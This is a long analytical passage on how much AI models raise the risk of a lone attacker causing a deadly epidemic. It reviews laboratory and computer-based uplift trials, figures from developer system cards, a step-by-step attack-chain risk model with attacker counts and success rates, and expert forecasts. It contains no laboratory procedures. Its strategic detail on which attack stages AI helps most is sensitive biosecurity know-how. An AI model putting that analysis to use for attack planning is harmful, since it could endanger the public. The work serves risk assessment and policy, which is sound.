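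Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge includes both routine skills and expert judgement. Routine manual skills take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and learning to follow a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They consider only this kind of expert judgement a serious barrier, and say the simplest routes to misuse do not require it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

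These figures show that basic laboratory skill is common. They are weaker evidence that a person can learn it alone, because most of those students had teachers. The time estimates are based on the SecureBio scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not on an experiment.

The trial gives some support to each side. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI. However, 17 of the 29 people who had a workable approach to the assembly task still failed. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

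This disagreement affects the risk multiplier. If basic skill is enough, people can acquire it with patience, and the remaining obstacles are knowledge and planning, where AI helps most. If an attack needs years of judgement, improved written advice may lead to more failed attempts but not many more successes. The answer probably depends on the type of attack, so a single multiplier for all of them would hide the point in dispute.

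### Larger gains at the computer

AI helps beginners much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is above the high end of the interval for a typical task in the Active Site trial.

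The study had two groups. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without. The first group was small, but each member worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison.

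Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the problem sets, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes this result less impressive. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online in full, although the researchers cut that part of the study short once they noticed.

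The two studies' results differ because a beginner can solve a problem that has a written answer by copying what the model produces, whereas in a laboratory they also have to recognise a wrong answer, turn a right one into physical work and notice when something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues' ratio measures how much AI improves the information a beginner ends up with, while Active Site's measures how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work.

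### Planning studies in the 2026 system cards

AI developers run their own studies, often with trained biologists, and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic ran one trial on writing a virology protocol and another on planning for a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with Claude got an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan with the new model, compared with 6.6 in the comparison group. The graders judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed.

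Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It made this judgement in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and repeated it three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The judgement is precautionary and does not require Anthropic to show that a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. In both cases, Anthropic also concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce experts in making new kinds of weapon.

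The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work that teams did with Opus 5.5. Across two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If the teams used all 16 hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about seven times as fast.

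But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic observed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model. The time saved is an estimate, because the quoted results do not come from a comparison with teams working without AI. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and doubts that this kind of test would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The public cannot use the version that Anthropic tested in this exercise. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The results therefore show how much the model can help approved users, and an ordinary customer with bad intentions would get less help.

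The published figures for OpenAI's newest models mostly measure what the models can do alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a set of biological tests for each of the company's two risk levels, High and Critical. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several of the tests, including one in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it carries out simulated laboratory work. None of the tests he describes compares how people perform with and without the model. The named biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model built for the life sciences, also measure only the model's own performance.

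SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. That makes a sudden rise in uplift from this release less likely. The result gives little evidence about how much uplift has risen in total since the Active Site trial, which used models several generations older.

### Which results can enter a risk model

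The studies report uplift in different units. An attack-chain model multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, so it cannot directly use results in most of these units.

| Study | People and work | Result with AI | Use in an attack-chain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Beginners in a laboratory | 5.2% success against 6.6%; 1.42 times the success on a typical task | Usable for beginners at the practical stage, as a range |
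| Zhang and colleagues | Beginners at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Needs a link between correct answers and practical success |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists writing plans | Score of 0.64 against 0.37 | Needs a link between scores and practical success |
| Mowshowitz, quoting Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | Expert teams writing reports | 15 working days to reproduce the work | Bears on an attacker's time, not on the chance of success |

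A risk ratio is the most convenient unit because, if AI changes only one stage, that stage's ratio is also the risk multiplier. But a ratio measured in one group may not hold in another. A ratio of 1.42 adds 2.8 percentage points for people with a 6.6% chance of success and about 23 points for people with a 55% chance. It is impossible for people who already succeed 80% of the time, because their success rate would exceed 100%. A modeller therefore needs the success rates with and without AI for people similar to the attackers in the model.

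Rubric scores are harder to use because the same averages can be consistent with very different changes in risk. In the Mythos Preview trial, plans averaged 6.6 critical failures in one group and 4.3 in the other. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan and failures occur independently at random, about 0.14% of plans in the first group and 1.4% in the second have none, a tenfold increase in workable plans. But if every plan shares one mistake that neither the biologists nor the model knows how to avoid, no plan in either group is workable, and the lower average has no effect on risk.

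The Active Site estimate of 1.42 is the best available input on practical work for a risk model of beginners using mid-2025 AI, and it should be entered with its full interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Adjusting it for 2026 AI models requires judgement. The reanalysis supports a higher figure, but the assembly task alone does not justify one as high as the 4.16 from the computer tests.

### What no public study measures

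The most important gap is that no public controlled study has measured how much AI helps people with some laboratory training, such as graduate students, technicians and working scientists, to do hands-on biology, although biologists with doctorates took part in the planning studies. Good advice is most likely to lead to a finished product when these people receive it, because they can recognise wrong advice and carry out correct advice. According to Jia and colleagues, there are also a great many of them.

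Trained people might gain less from AI than beginners in relative terms, since they succeed more often without help. But a small relative gain among trained people could still add more successful attackers than a large one among beginners. For example, with invented numbers, raising the success rate of 1,000 trained people from 20% to 24% would add 40 successes, while tripling the success rate of 1,000 beginners from 0.5% to 1.5% would add ten. A study of beginners therefore can't show how much AI adds to the total risk.

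No one has published a controlled study of a whole project, from obtaining materials to a finished product, or of people working for longer than the eight weeks in the Active Site trial. In a review of Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to expand its studies with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. Studies with human participants are slow. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after the developers had released newer models.

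## A step-by-step estimate of the risk from a lone biological attacker

To turn the success rate from an uplift study into a yearly probability, an analyst needs an attack-chain model, which multiplies the number of people who might attack by their chance of passing each stage and by the harm that follows. Righetti published the fullest public model of this kind for biology in 2025, at GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern advanced AI. He estimated that if a trial found that AI enabled 10% more science graduates to make a dangerous virus, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

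This estimate is conditional. Righetti did not claim that any 2025 model had this effect, and he omitted safeguards so that developers could see how much safeguards would help. His starting figure is therefore close to a pre-AI rate. His second figure leaves out the filters that developers already run, so it is not a baseline for the risk without a rule.

### What the estimate covers

The attackers are one to five people who intend harm and take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state, though they may share an ideology with one. The outcome is again a spreading disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The anthrax letters of 2001 would not count, because anthrax does not normally spread between people and too few people died. Aum Shinrikyo would also be excluded because it had more than five attackers.

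Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill as many people. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The scenario covers a narrow range of attackers but a huge range of outcomes, since an epidemic could kill 10,000 people or 10 million.

### The six inputs

Righetti splits the world's potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics), and everyone else. He counts only people who could afford the equipment. The brackets in the table are 90% credible intervals.

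| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% or 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% or 67% (40–100%) | 26% or 33% (10–70%) | 26% or 33% (10–70%) |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
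| Escalation to an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

Where a cell has two central values, Righetti's own tables disagree.

**Number of people.** Righetti estimates this input mostly by counting science graduates. American universities award about 435,000 science degrees a year. He multiplies that by the number of graduating classes still of working age, discounts older classes because fewer people took such degrees and some skills have faded, keeps roughly the half who could spend between $10,000 and $100,000, and multiplies by about four to cover the world. The figure for doctorates is the least well supported. His method gives about 100,000, but he raised it to 150,000, partly because of an unpublished private study.

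**Laboratory success** is the share of people who could make a known virus of moderate difficulty if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. The figures are judgements. An earlier group of 12 experts had put the chance at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. Righetti also drew on the expert survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), where the answers imply 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for graduates. As a check, he multiplied error rates borrowed from surgery and other technical work, which gave about 13% and 0.02%. The experts he interviewed ranged from those who thought a biologist would struggle outside their own specialty to those who thought most novices could manage with online help.

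The risk depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from case studies of terrorist plots, the survey, and data on activities such as diets and online courses that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. The surveyed experts put a graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve, so nearly two-thirds of the expected successes come from the few who persist for at least a year.

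**Operational success.** Someone who can make a virus in a well-run laboratory still has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory of their own, escape notice and release the result. Righetti has no direct data on this and relies on comparisons. Four obstacles with a 30% failure rate each would leave about 24% of people. Only 11% of terrorist attacks in the United States kill anyone, which he treats as something of a lower bound, while 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies in another study succeeded, which he treats as an upper one. He settles on about 20% for novices in general, then raises it for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. (His summary tables label this row as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation works only if it is the share who are not.)

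**Intent** is the share of people who, in a given year, would put at least a month of effort into causing an epidemic. The estimate relies on comparisons with other kinds of violence and needs closer examination, which follows.

**Escalation.** Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that some known virus could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. That comes to 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations and gives the survey little weight because its respondents split into two camps on whether any suitable virus is known.

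**Deaths.** The evidence comes from natural epidemics and is plentiful. Righetti derives averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths from most of his sources. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so a large part of the average comes from catastrophes worse than any modern pandemic. His interval starts at 100,000 deaths, ten times the 10,000-death endpoint, so he assumes that an outbreak that passes the endpoint will rarely stop soon afterwards.

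### Where the figure for intent comes from

Righetti's main comparison is with past attempts to get unconventional weapons. A colleague reviewed the case histories and judged who would plausibly have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. She found about two cases involving people with science degrees. Righetti treats this as two cases per 200 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year), or 0.01 cases per million people a year.

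This conversion is hard to reproduce. He describes the two cases as spread over 30 years. For 20 million graduates, that is 600 million person-years, which would give 0.003 cases per million person-years. His appendix instead gets 0.01 by taking 13 recorded attempts by individuals to get biological agents other than toxins, assuming that about half of those individuals had a degree, and dividing by 630 million person-years.

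Other comparisons give very different figures. In the main text, Righetti likens epidemic terrorism to plots to assassinate American presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. That is ten times the first estimate, and the 0.03 he uses for graduates is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Airline pilots deliberately crash their planes at a rate of about 0.3 per million pilots a year, and he thinks epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer, which points to 0.03 or less. An estimate based on the number of people with extreme beliefs gives 0.00002 to 0.01. Some survey answers implied as many as 100 per million, which he considered unreasonable.

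The assassination figure in the main text looks like a mistake. The appendix divides the same 32 plots by about 13 billion person-years (175 million adults over some 75 years), which gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. That is about a thirtieth of the main text's figure. With this correction, the comparison lowers the estimate of intent fourfold instead of raising it tenfold. The appendix then concludes that one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year, or 0.001 per million. The upper end of its interval is 0.02, which is below the 0.03 used in the main calculation.

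The higher figure implies that about 2.6 people a year worldwide spend a month or more trying to cause an epidemic, which comes from multiplying each group's size by its rate of intent. That is about 80 people over 30 years, but the case histories contain only two. Some experts believed there were about 30 hidden ricin attempts for every known one. The same ratio here would give 60 hidden attempts, enough to explain most of the difference, but the estimate would then depend on nearly all such people having escaped public notice.

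### The calculation, before and after AI

Of 20 million science graduates, 1% could make the virus, which leaves 200,000. A third of those would also get past the operational obstacles, which leaves 66,000. At a yearly rate of 0.03 attempts per million people, they would make 0.002 attempts a year, or one every 500 years. One attempt in five becomes an epidemic, so graduates would cause an epidemic about every 2,500 years.

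Righetti then supposes that AI has passed two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of graduates who can make the virus within three months. In the second, a panel of judges gives attack plans written by graduates with AI an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in the RAND study.

He translates this into the following changes:

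- Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for doctorates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else.
- Intent doubles for graduates and for everyone else, because more people will try something that looks achievable.
- Operational success stays where it was, for reasons that have to do with how the stages are linked.

Multiplying the central values from his summary table gives these results:

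| | Capable people, before | Capable people, with AI | Yearly probability, before | Yearly probability, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 726,000 | 0.04% | 0.87% |
| Other people | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| Total | 152,000 | 1,426,000 | 0.17% | 1.38% |
| Righetti's reported medians | 89,000 | 981,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% |

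His 90% intervals for the probability are 0.02% to 1.4% before AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

Before AI, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than 130 to one. With AI, graduates account for 63%. In this scenario, AI raises the risk mainly by giving graduates, a very large group who would otherwise almost always fail, a one in nine chance of success.

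A trial could measure the change in graduates' laboratory success, which explains less than half of the increase. That change alone raises the total from 0.17% to 0.57%. Adding Righetti's assumptions about the other two groups raises it to 0.81%, and then doubling intent raises it to 1.38%. Righetti makes a similar point with his own simulations. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their intent, to one per million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000.

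In a harsher scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and average deaths to 10 million, which gives a yearly probability of 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) and 52,000 expected deaths.

### Why the central values do not reproduce the medians

Righetti had a computer draw a value for each input from its range, multiply them, and repeat this 100,000 times, rather than multiplying central values. The figures he reports are the medians of the results. Most of the ranges have a long tail of high values, so their averages are well above their medians.

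Righetti uses a lognormal distribution for the number of deaths in an epidemic. If its 90% interval runs from 100,000 to 10 million, the median is about 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. His central value of 2.5 million is therefore close to the mean. Multiplying it by 0.17% gives about 4,300 deaths a year, about twice his reported median.

The average is the right number for policy because an expected annual loss is an average. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians of the range of possible expected losses. If those ranges are roughly lognormal too, their averages are about four times as high, at 8,000 and nearly 60,000 deaths a year. The extra loss from AI would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of the 12,000 he reports. The average is much less reliable than the median, though, because it depends heavily on the far tail, where the evidence is thinnest.

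He also converts the 12,000 deaths into about $100 billion a year, using an American value of $8.75 million per life saved. Most of the victims would live outside the United States, so a global value may be more appropriate. At the $3 million he suggests in his appendix as a defensible global value, the figure is $36 billion.

The disagreement between his tables over operational success is a separate problem. The text puts it at 50% for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, while the tables have 33% or 26% for graduates and others. Holding everything else fixed, the choice changes the results like this:

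| Operational success, graduates and others | Yearly probability, before | Yearly probability, with AI | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7.0 |
| 33% | 0.17% | 1.38% | 7.9 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1.96% | 9.8 |

The lowest value comes closest to the reported medians, so the simulation probably used it. The discrepancy barely affects the starting figure, because doctorates account for most of it and their value hardly varies between the tables.

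Unlike the probabilities, the multiplier doesn't depend on the estimates for escalation and deaths, including the 20%, because these are the same before and after AI and cancel in the ratio. Errors in intent cancel only if they are the same for every group. If every group's intent were 30 times lower, as the appendix figure suggests, the probabilities would fall to 0.006% and 0.05%, and the multiplier would still be about 8. If intent were 30 times lower only for graduates and others, the probabilities would be 0.12% and 0.28%, and the multiplier would be 2.3. If people with doctorates were no more inclined to attack than graduates, the multiplier would rise to 18, because the probability before AI would be much lower. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on the assumption that biologists are ten times as likely as other graduates to try, which is supported only by plausible reasons (they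 know what is possible and are more likely to succeed) and one suspected case, Bruce Ivins.

### What the reviewers thought

Six biosecurity specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Each was asked to spend about five hours on the review. They made their own estimate of every input, saw the result those estimates implied, and then gave a final judgement, which could differ from that result.

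The panel's median estimate of the probability rose from 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and its estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists' probability estimate rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The multiplier is therefore about 6 for the whole panel and 3 for the specialists, compared with Righetti's 7. The specialists also thought that AI would produce 350,000 capable people, far fewer than his 981,000.

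The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which tends to pull answers towards the figures on the page. The medians also hide wide differences, and some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. One reviewer did not see AI solving a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected a stronger effect than most of the others did. Still, the reviewers knew the field and could have rejected the model's output, and they mostly stayed within about a factor of two of it.

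### The ten-point gain and the measured result

Righetti's trial was hypothetical when he wrote. It would last three months and have 100 participants with science degrees, $100,000 to spend, and a comparison group using the internet and AI models of 2023. The closest trial to it is Active Site's, in which Hong and colleagues found a slightly lower success rate with AI (5.2%) than without it (6.6%).

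That is a difference of minus 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly minus 10 to plus 7, which excludes a ten-point gain. The trial could not rule out a doubling, but even that would add only 6.6 points, short of Righetti's threshold. So the leading models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the laboratory condition of his scenario, at least for beginners working for eight weeks. The comparison group had no AI at all, which should have made a gain easier to find than in his design. But his participants would have had finished degrees and more time, and the models have improved since.

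Suppose AI multiplies graduates' laboratory success by 1.42, the trial's pooled estimate for a typical task, and changes nothing else. The yearly probability then rises from 0.17% to 0.19%, and the estimate's full interval (0.74 to 2.62) gives a range of 0.16% to 0.24%. If the same factor applies to all three groups, the probability is 0.25%, with a range of 0.13% to 0.45%. On these inputs, the risk multiplier for mid-2025 AI is between 1.1 and 1.4, well below 7.

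But Righetti's threshold is in percentage points. In his model, each extra point of laboratory success among graduates adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly probability. For the trial's beginners, a factor of 1.42 means 2.8 extra points. Adding those to the assumed 1% success rate raises the total yearly probability to 0.28% instead of 0.19%.

The trial also suggests that the 1% may be too low. Its internet group succeeded 6.6% of the time in eight weeks, while the surveyed experts expected 0.8% of graduates to succeed after three months. The trial's tasks may have been easier than the one Righetti had in mind. But if graduates had a 6.6% chance of success, the risk before AI would be 0.4% a year, more than twice his central estimate.

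He also applies the ten-point gain to every graduate with intent, although trial participants are paid to stay for three months and, by his own estimate, only about a third of would-be attackers would last that long. If only that third got the gain, graduates' success rate would rise by about three points on average, and the figure with AI would drop from 1.38% to 0.84%. This adjustment may be too large, because AI might help the more persistent attackers by more than ten points, or help some people succeed before they give up.

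### Stages that depend on one another

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage is correct only if each chance assumes the attacker has passed the earlier stages. Several reviewers of an earlier draft pointed out that laboratory and operational success are probably linked, because someone who manages a difficult procedure alone is likely to be capable and determined in other ways too. Righetti therefore raised his estimate of operational success above the 20% he gave for novices in general, but he did so by judgement and did not build the link into the model.

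Once AI raises the share of graduates who can make the virus from 1% to 11%, most of those who can are more ordinary people, so their average operational success should fall. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning exactly offsets this fall, so better planning in his scenario keeps the success rate the same and does not raise it. If AI helped in the laboratory but not with planning, and operational success fell to 20%, the yearly probability would be about 0.9% instead of 1.4%.

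An estimate can also be too low, because people who multiply many small probabilities often forget to raise the later ones for attackers who succeeded at the earlier steps. Righetti warned his reviewers about this. One replied that the two stages were too intertwined to separate, and several doubted that operational success was a useful input at all.

Intent and ability are also linked. Righetti gives biologists a higher intent partly because they are more likely to succeed. Someone who expects to need a year for a 1% chance has less reason to start than someone who expects to need three months for a 20% chance. Graduates whose chance rises from 1% to 11% should therefore become much more interested, and doubling their intent may be too small an increase. If their intent rose to the biologists' 0.3 per million, the yearly probability with AI would be 4.9%, compared with 0.8% if it did not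 change. One reviewer considered raising the graduates' intent but decided that this was too speculative, and two others made the same point.

No trial can measure this effect, and it changes the estimate by a factor of six. Police and intelligence agencies may have relevant evidence, such as how many people now ask about these weapons and how that number has changed.

### The attackers left out

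Righetti regards his estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, because it excludes larger groups, states and weapons that do not spread. He expects AI to add less to the abilities of well-funded groups, which can already hire experts. That is a reason to expect AI to multiply the risk from these groups by only a small factor, but the increase could still be large if their risk without AI is already high.

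States may well be the larger source of risk before AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie roughly estimated a 1% annual chance of a state attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people. If only a fifth of those attacks passed 10,000 deaths through a spreading disease, states would contribute 0.2% a year, compared with 0.15% from lone attackers in Righetti's estimate. Applying Righetti's multiplier of 7 to the combined 0.35% would give 2.45%. If AI raised only the risk from lone attackers, to 1.05%, the total would be 1.25%, or about 3.6 times the combined risk before AI.

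## Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Righetti built his probability from six inputs, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict uncertain events, asked people to estimate the whole probability directly. In the institute's 2025 survey, which supplied some of Righetti's inputs, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change if AI models passed certain tests, and if developers and governments adopted certain safeguards.

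The 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Over three-quarters had a doctorate, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and some of the other test results raised it by about as much. The paper describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

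The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is a forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever AI capabilities, safeguards and laws each respondent expected by then. Multiplying it by a risk multiplier for AI would count some of AI's contribution to the risk twice.

### Safeguards and DNA-order screening

Williams and colleagues also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a known, moderately difficult virus. The median estimate was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their strongest models from being downloaded and protected their models against attempts to get around the safeguards, and if the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

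On these figures, the two measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or nearly 90%. A regulator could not credit a rule on AI with all of that reduction, because screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never used a model, and developers already run some of the safeguards voluntarily. The estimate also assumes that the strongest models stay proprietary, which no rule can achieve for models that people have already downloaded.

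### Tests that models passed early

Most of the experts expected models to reach the tested capabilities between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also passed a second test by then, which required long written answers about biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5%, but there are good reasons not to use that figure. Experts asked to imagine a model passing the virology test in early 2026 had to imagine progress years faster than they expected, so their 1.5% probably reflects whatever else such fast progress might bring, as well as the test itself. Also, o3 was one of the models that Active Site gave to beginners in its laboratory trial, and they completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI. So o3's test result, which the median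 expert associated with a fivefold rise in risk, was a poor guide to how much the model would help in a laboratory.

The institute surveyed a second panel after o3 had passed the test. That panel's median forecast was again 0.3%, not the higher figure, for a slightly broader outcome.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

In the second survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of Active Site's trial before learning the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most overestimated how well the beginners would do, with or without AI.

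| Median prediction | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and none of the differences between them is statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than three-quarters of the samples.

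Chance could explain part of the forecasters' error. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%, so the median forecast of 12% for that group may have been roughly right. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. That range excludes both the 27% forecast for the AI group and the superforecasters' 16%.

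The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately but the ratio between them most accurately. Their median predictions imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks with their pooled model. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard laboratory work is for a beginner more than how much AI helps, perhaps because the work has become easy for them. A risk model needs estimates of both the success rate and the effect of AI, and the same people may not be the best judges of both.

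### How the result changed the risk forecasts

The second panel forecast the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast before the results was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or lower and a quarter said 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues count 26 forecasters who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised them, although they also write that most revised down slightly. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

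The forecasts also moved closer together, probably partly because forecasters adjusted towards the group, which can happen whether or not the group is right. METR reports that the trial settled a disagreement about how capable beginners are to start with, which would also bring the estimates closer.

### From beginners' success to risk

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how various results from a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, would affect their estimates of the risk. In the main example, 25% of the beginners with AI finish the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, a task uplift of five.

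| Beginners who finish with AI | Forecast risk | Success compared with the 5% case | Risk compared with the 5% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 5 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3% | 10 times | 4.3 times |

Someone who used the task uplift as the risk multiplier would have predicted 1.5% in the second row and 3% in the third, more than twice what the forecasters said. Their answers do lie close to a straight line:

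forecast risk = 0.2% + 0.02 × beginners' success rate

This gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. A line through three medians is a rough summary, but it separates a fixed part of the risk, which beginners' skill does not affect, from a part that rises in proportion to their skill. At a success rate of 5%, the fixed part is two-thirds of the total.

The table is more reliable for how risk changes with the success rate than for the absolute level of risk. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecasts were that 27% of the AI group would finish and that the risk was 0.3%, but the table gives a risk of 0.7% for nearly the same success rate. After the actual result of 5.2%, the median risk forecast was 0.2%, while the table gives 0.3% for a 5% success rate. Medians of separate questions can disagree because the median forecaster may be a different person for each question, but the mismatch is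 as large as some of the changes a regulator would want to measure.

With that caution, the line can convert trial results into risk multipliers. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 raises the yearly risk from 0.33% to 0.39%, a multiplier of about 1.2. The full interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, gives multipliers from 0.9 to 1.6. METR's example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find is a gain of 15 percentage points, which on this line would double the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.6%.

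Righetti's model is about twice as steep, with each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adding about 0.04 points to the yearly risk. The difference in endpoints explains little of this, because almost every epidemic in his model that passes 10,000 deaths also passes 100,000. A better explanation is that the trial's harmless virus is easier to make than the one he had in mind, so an extra success in the trial should add less to the estimated risk.

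The forecasters did not expect such gains soon. After seeing the 2025 result, their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it repeated it in 2030. On the line, 11% corresponds to a risk of about 0.4%. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a gap of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters probably agreed so closely because they stayed near the number they had just seen. This panel had overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, while the 2025 panel had underestimated how fast models would pass written tests, so their record does not clearly show whether the new forecasts are too high or too low. The later reanalysis of the trial's notebooks found that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that misled beginners, which is a reason to expect more than 7%.

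### Why risk might rise more slowly than skill

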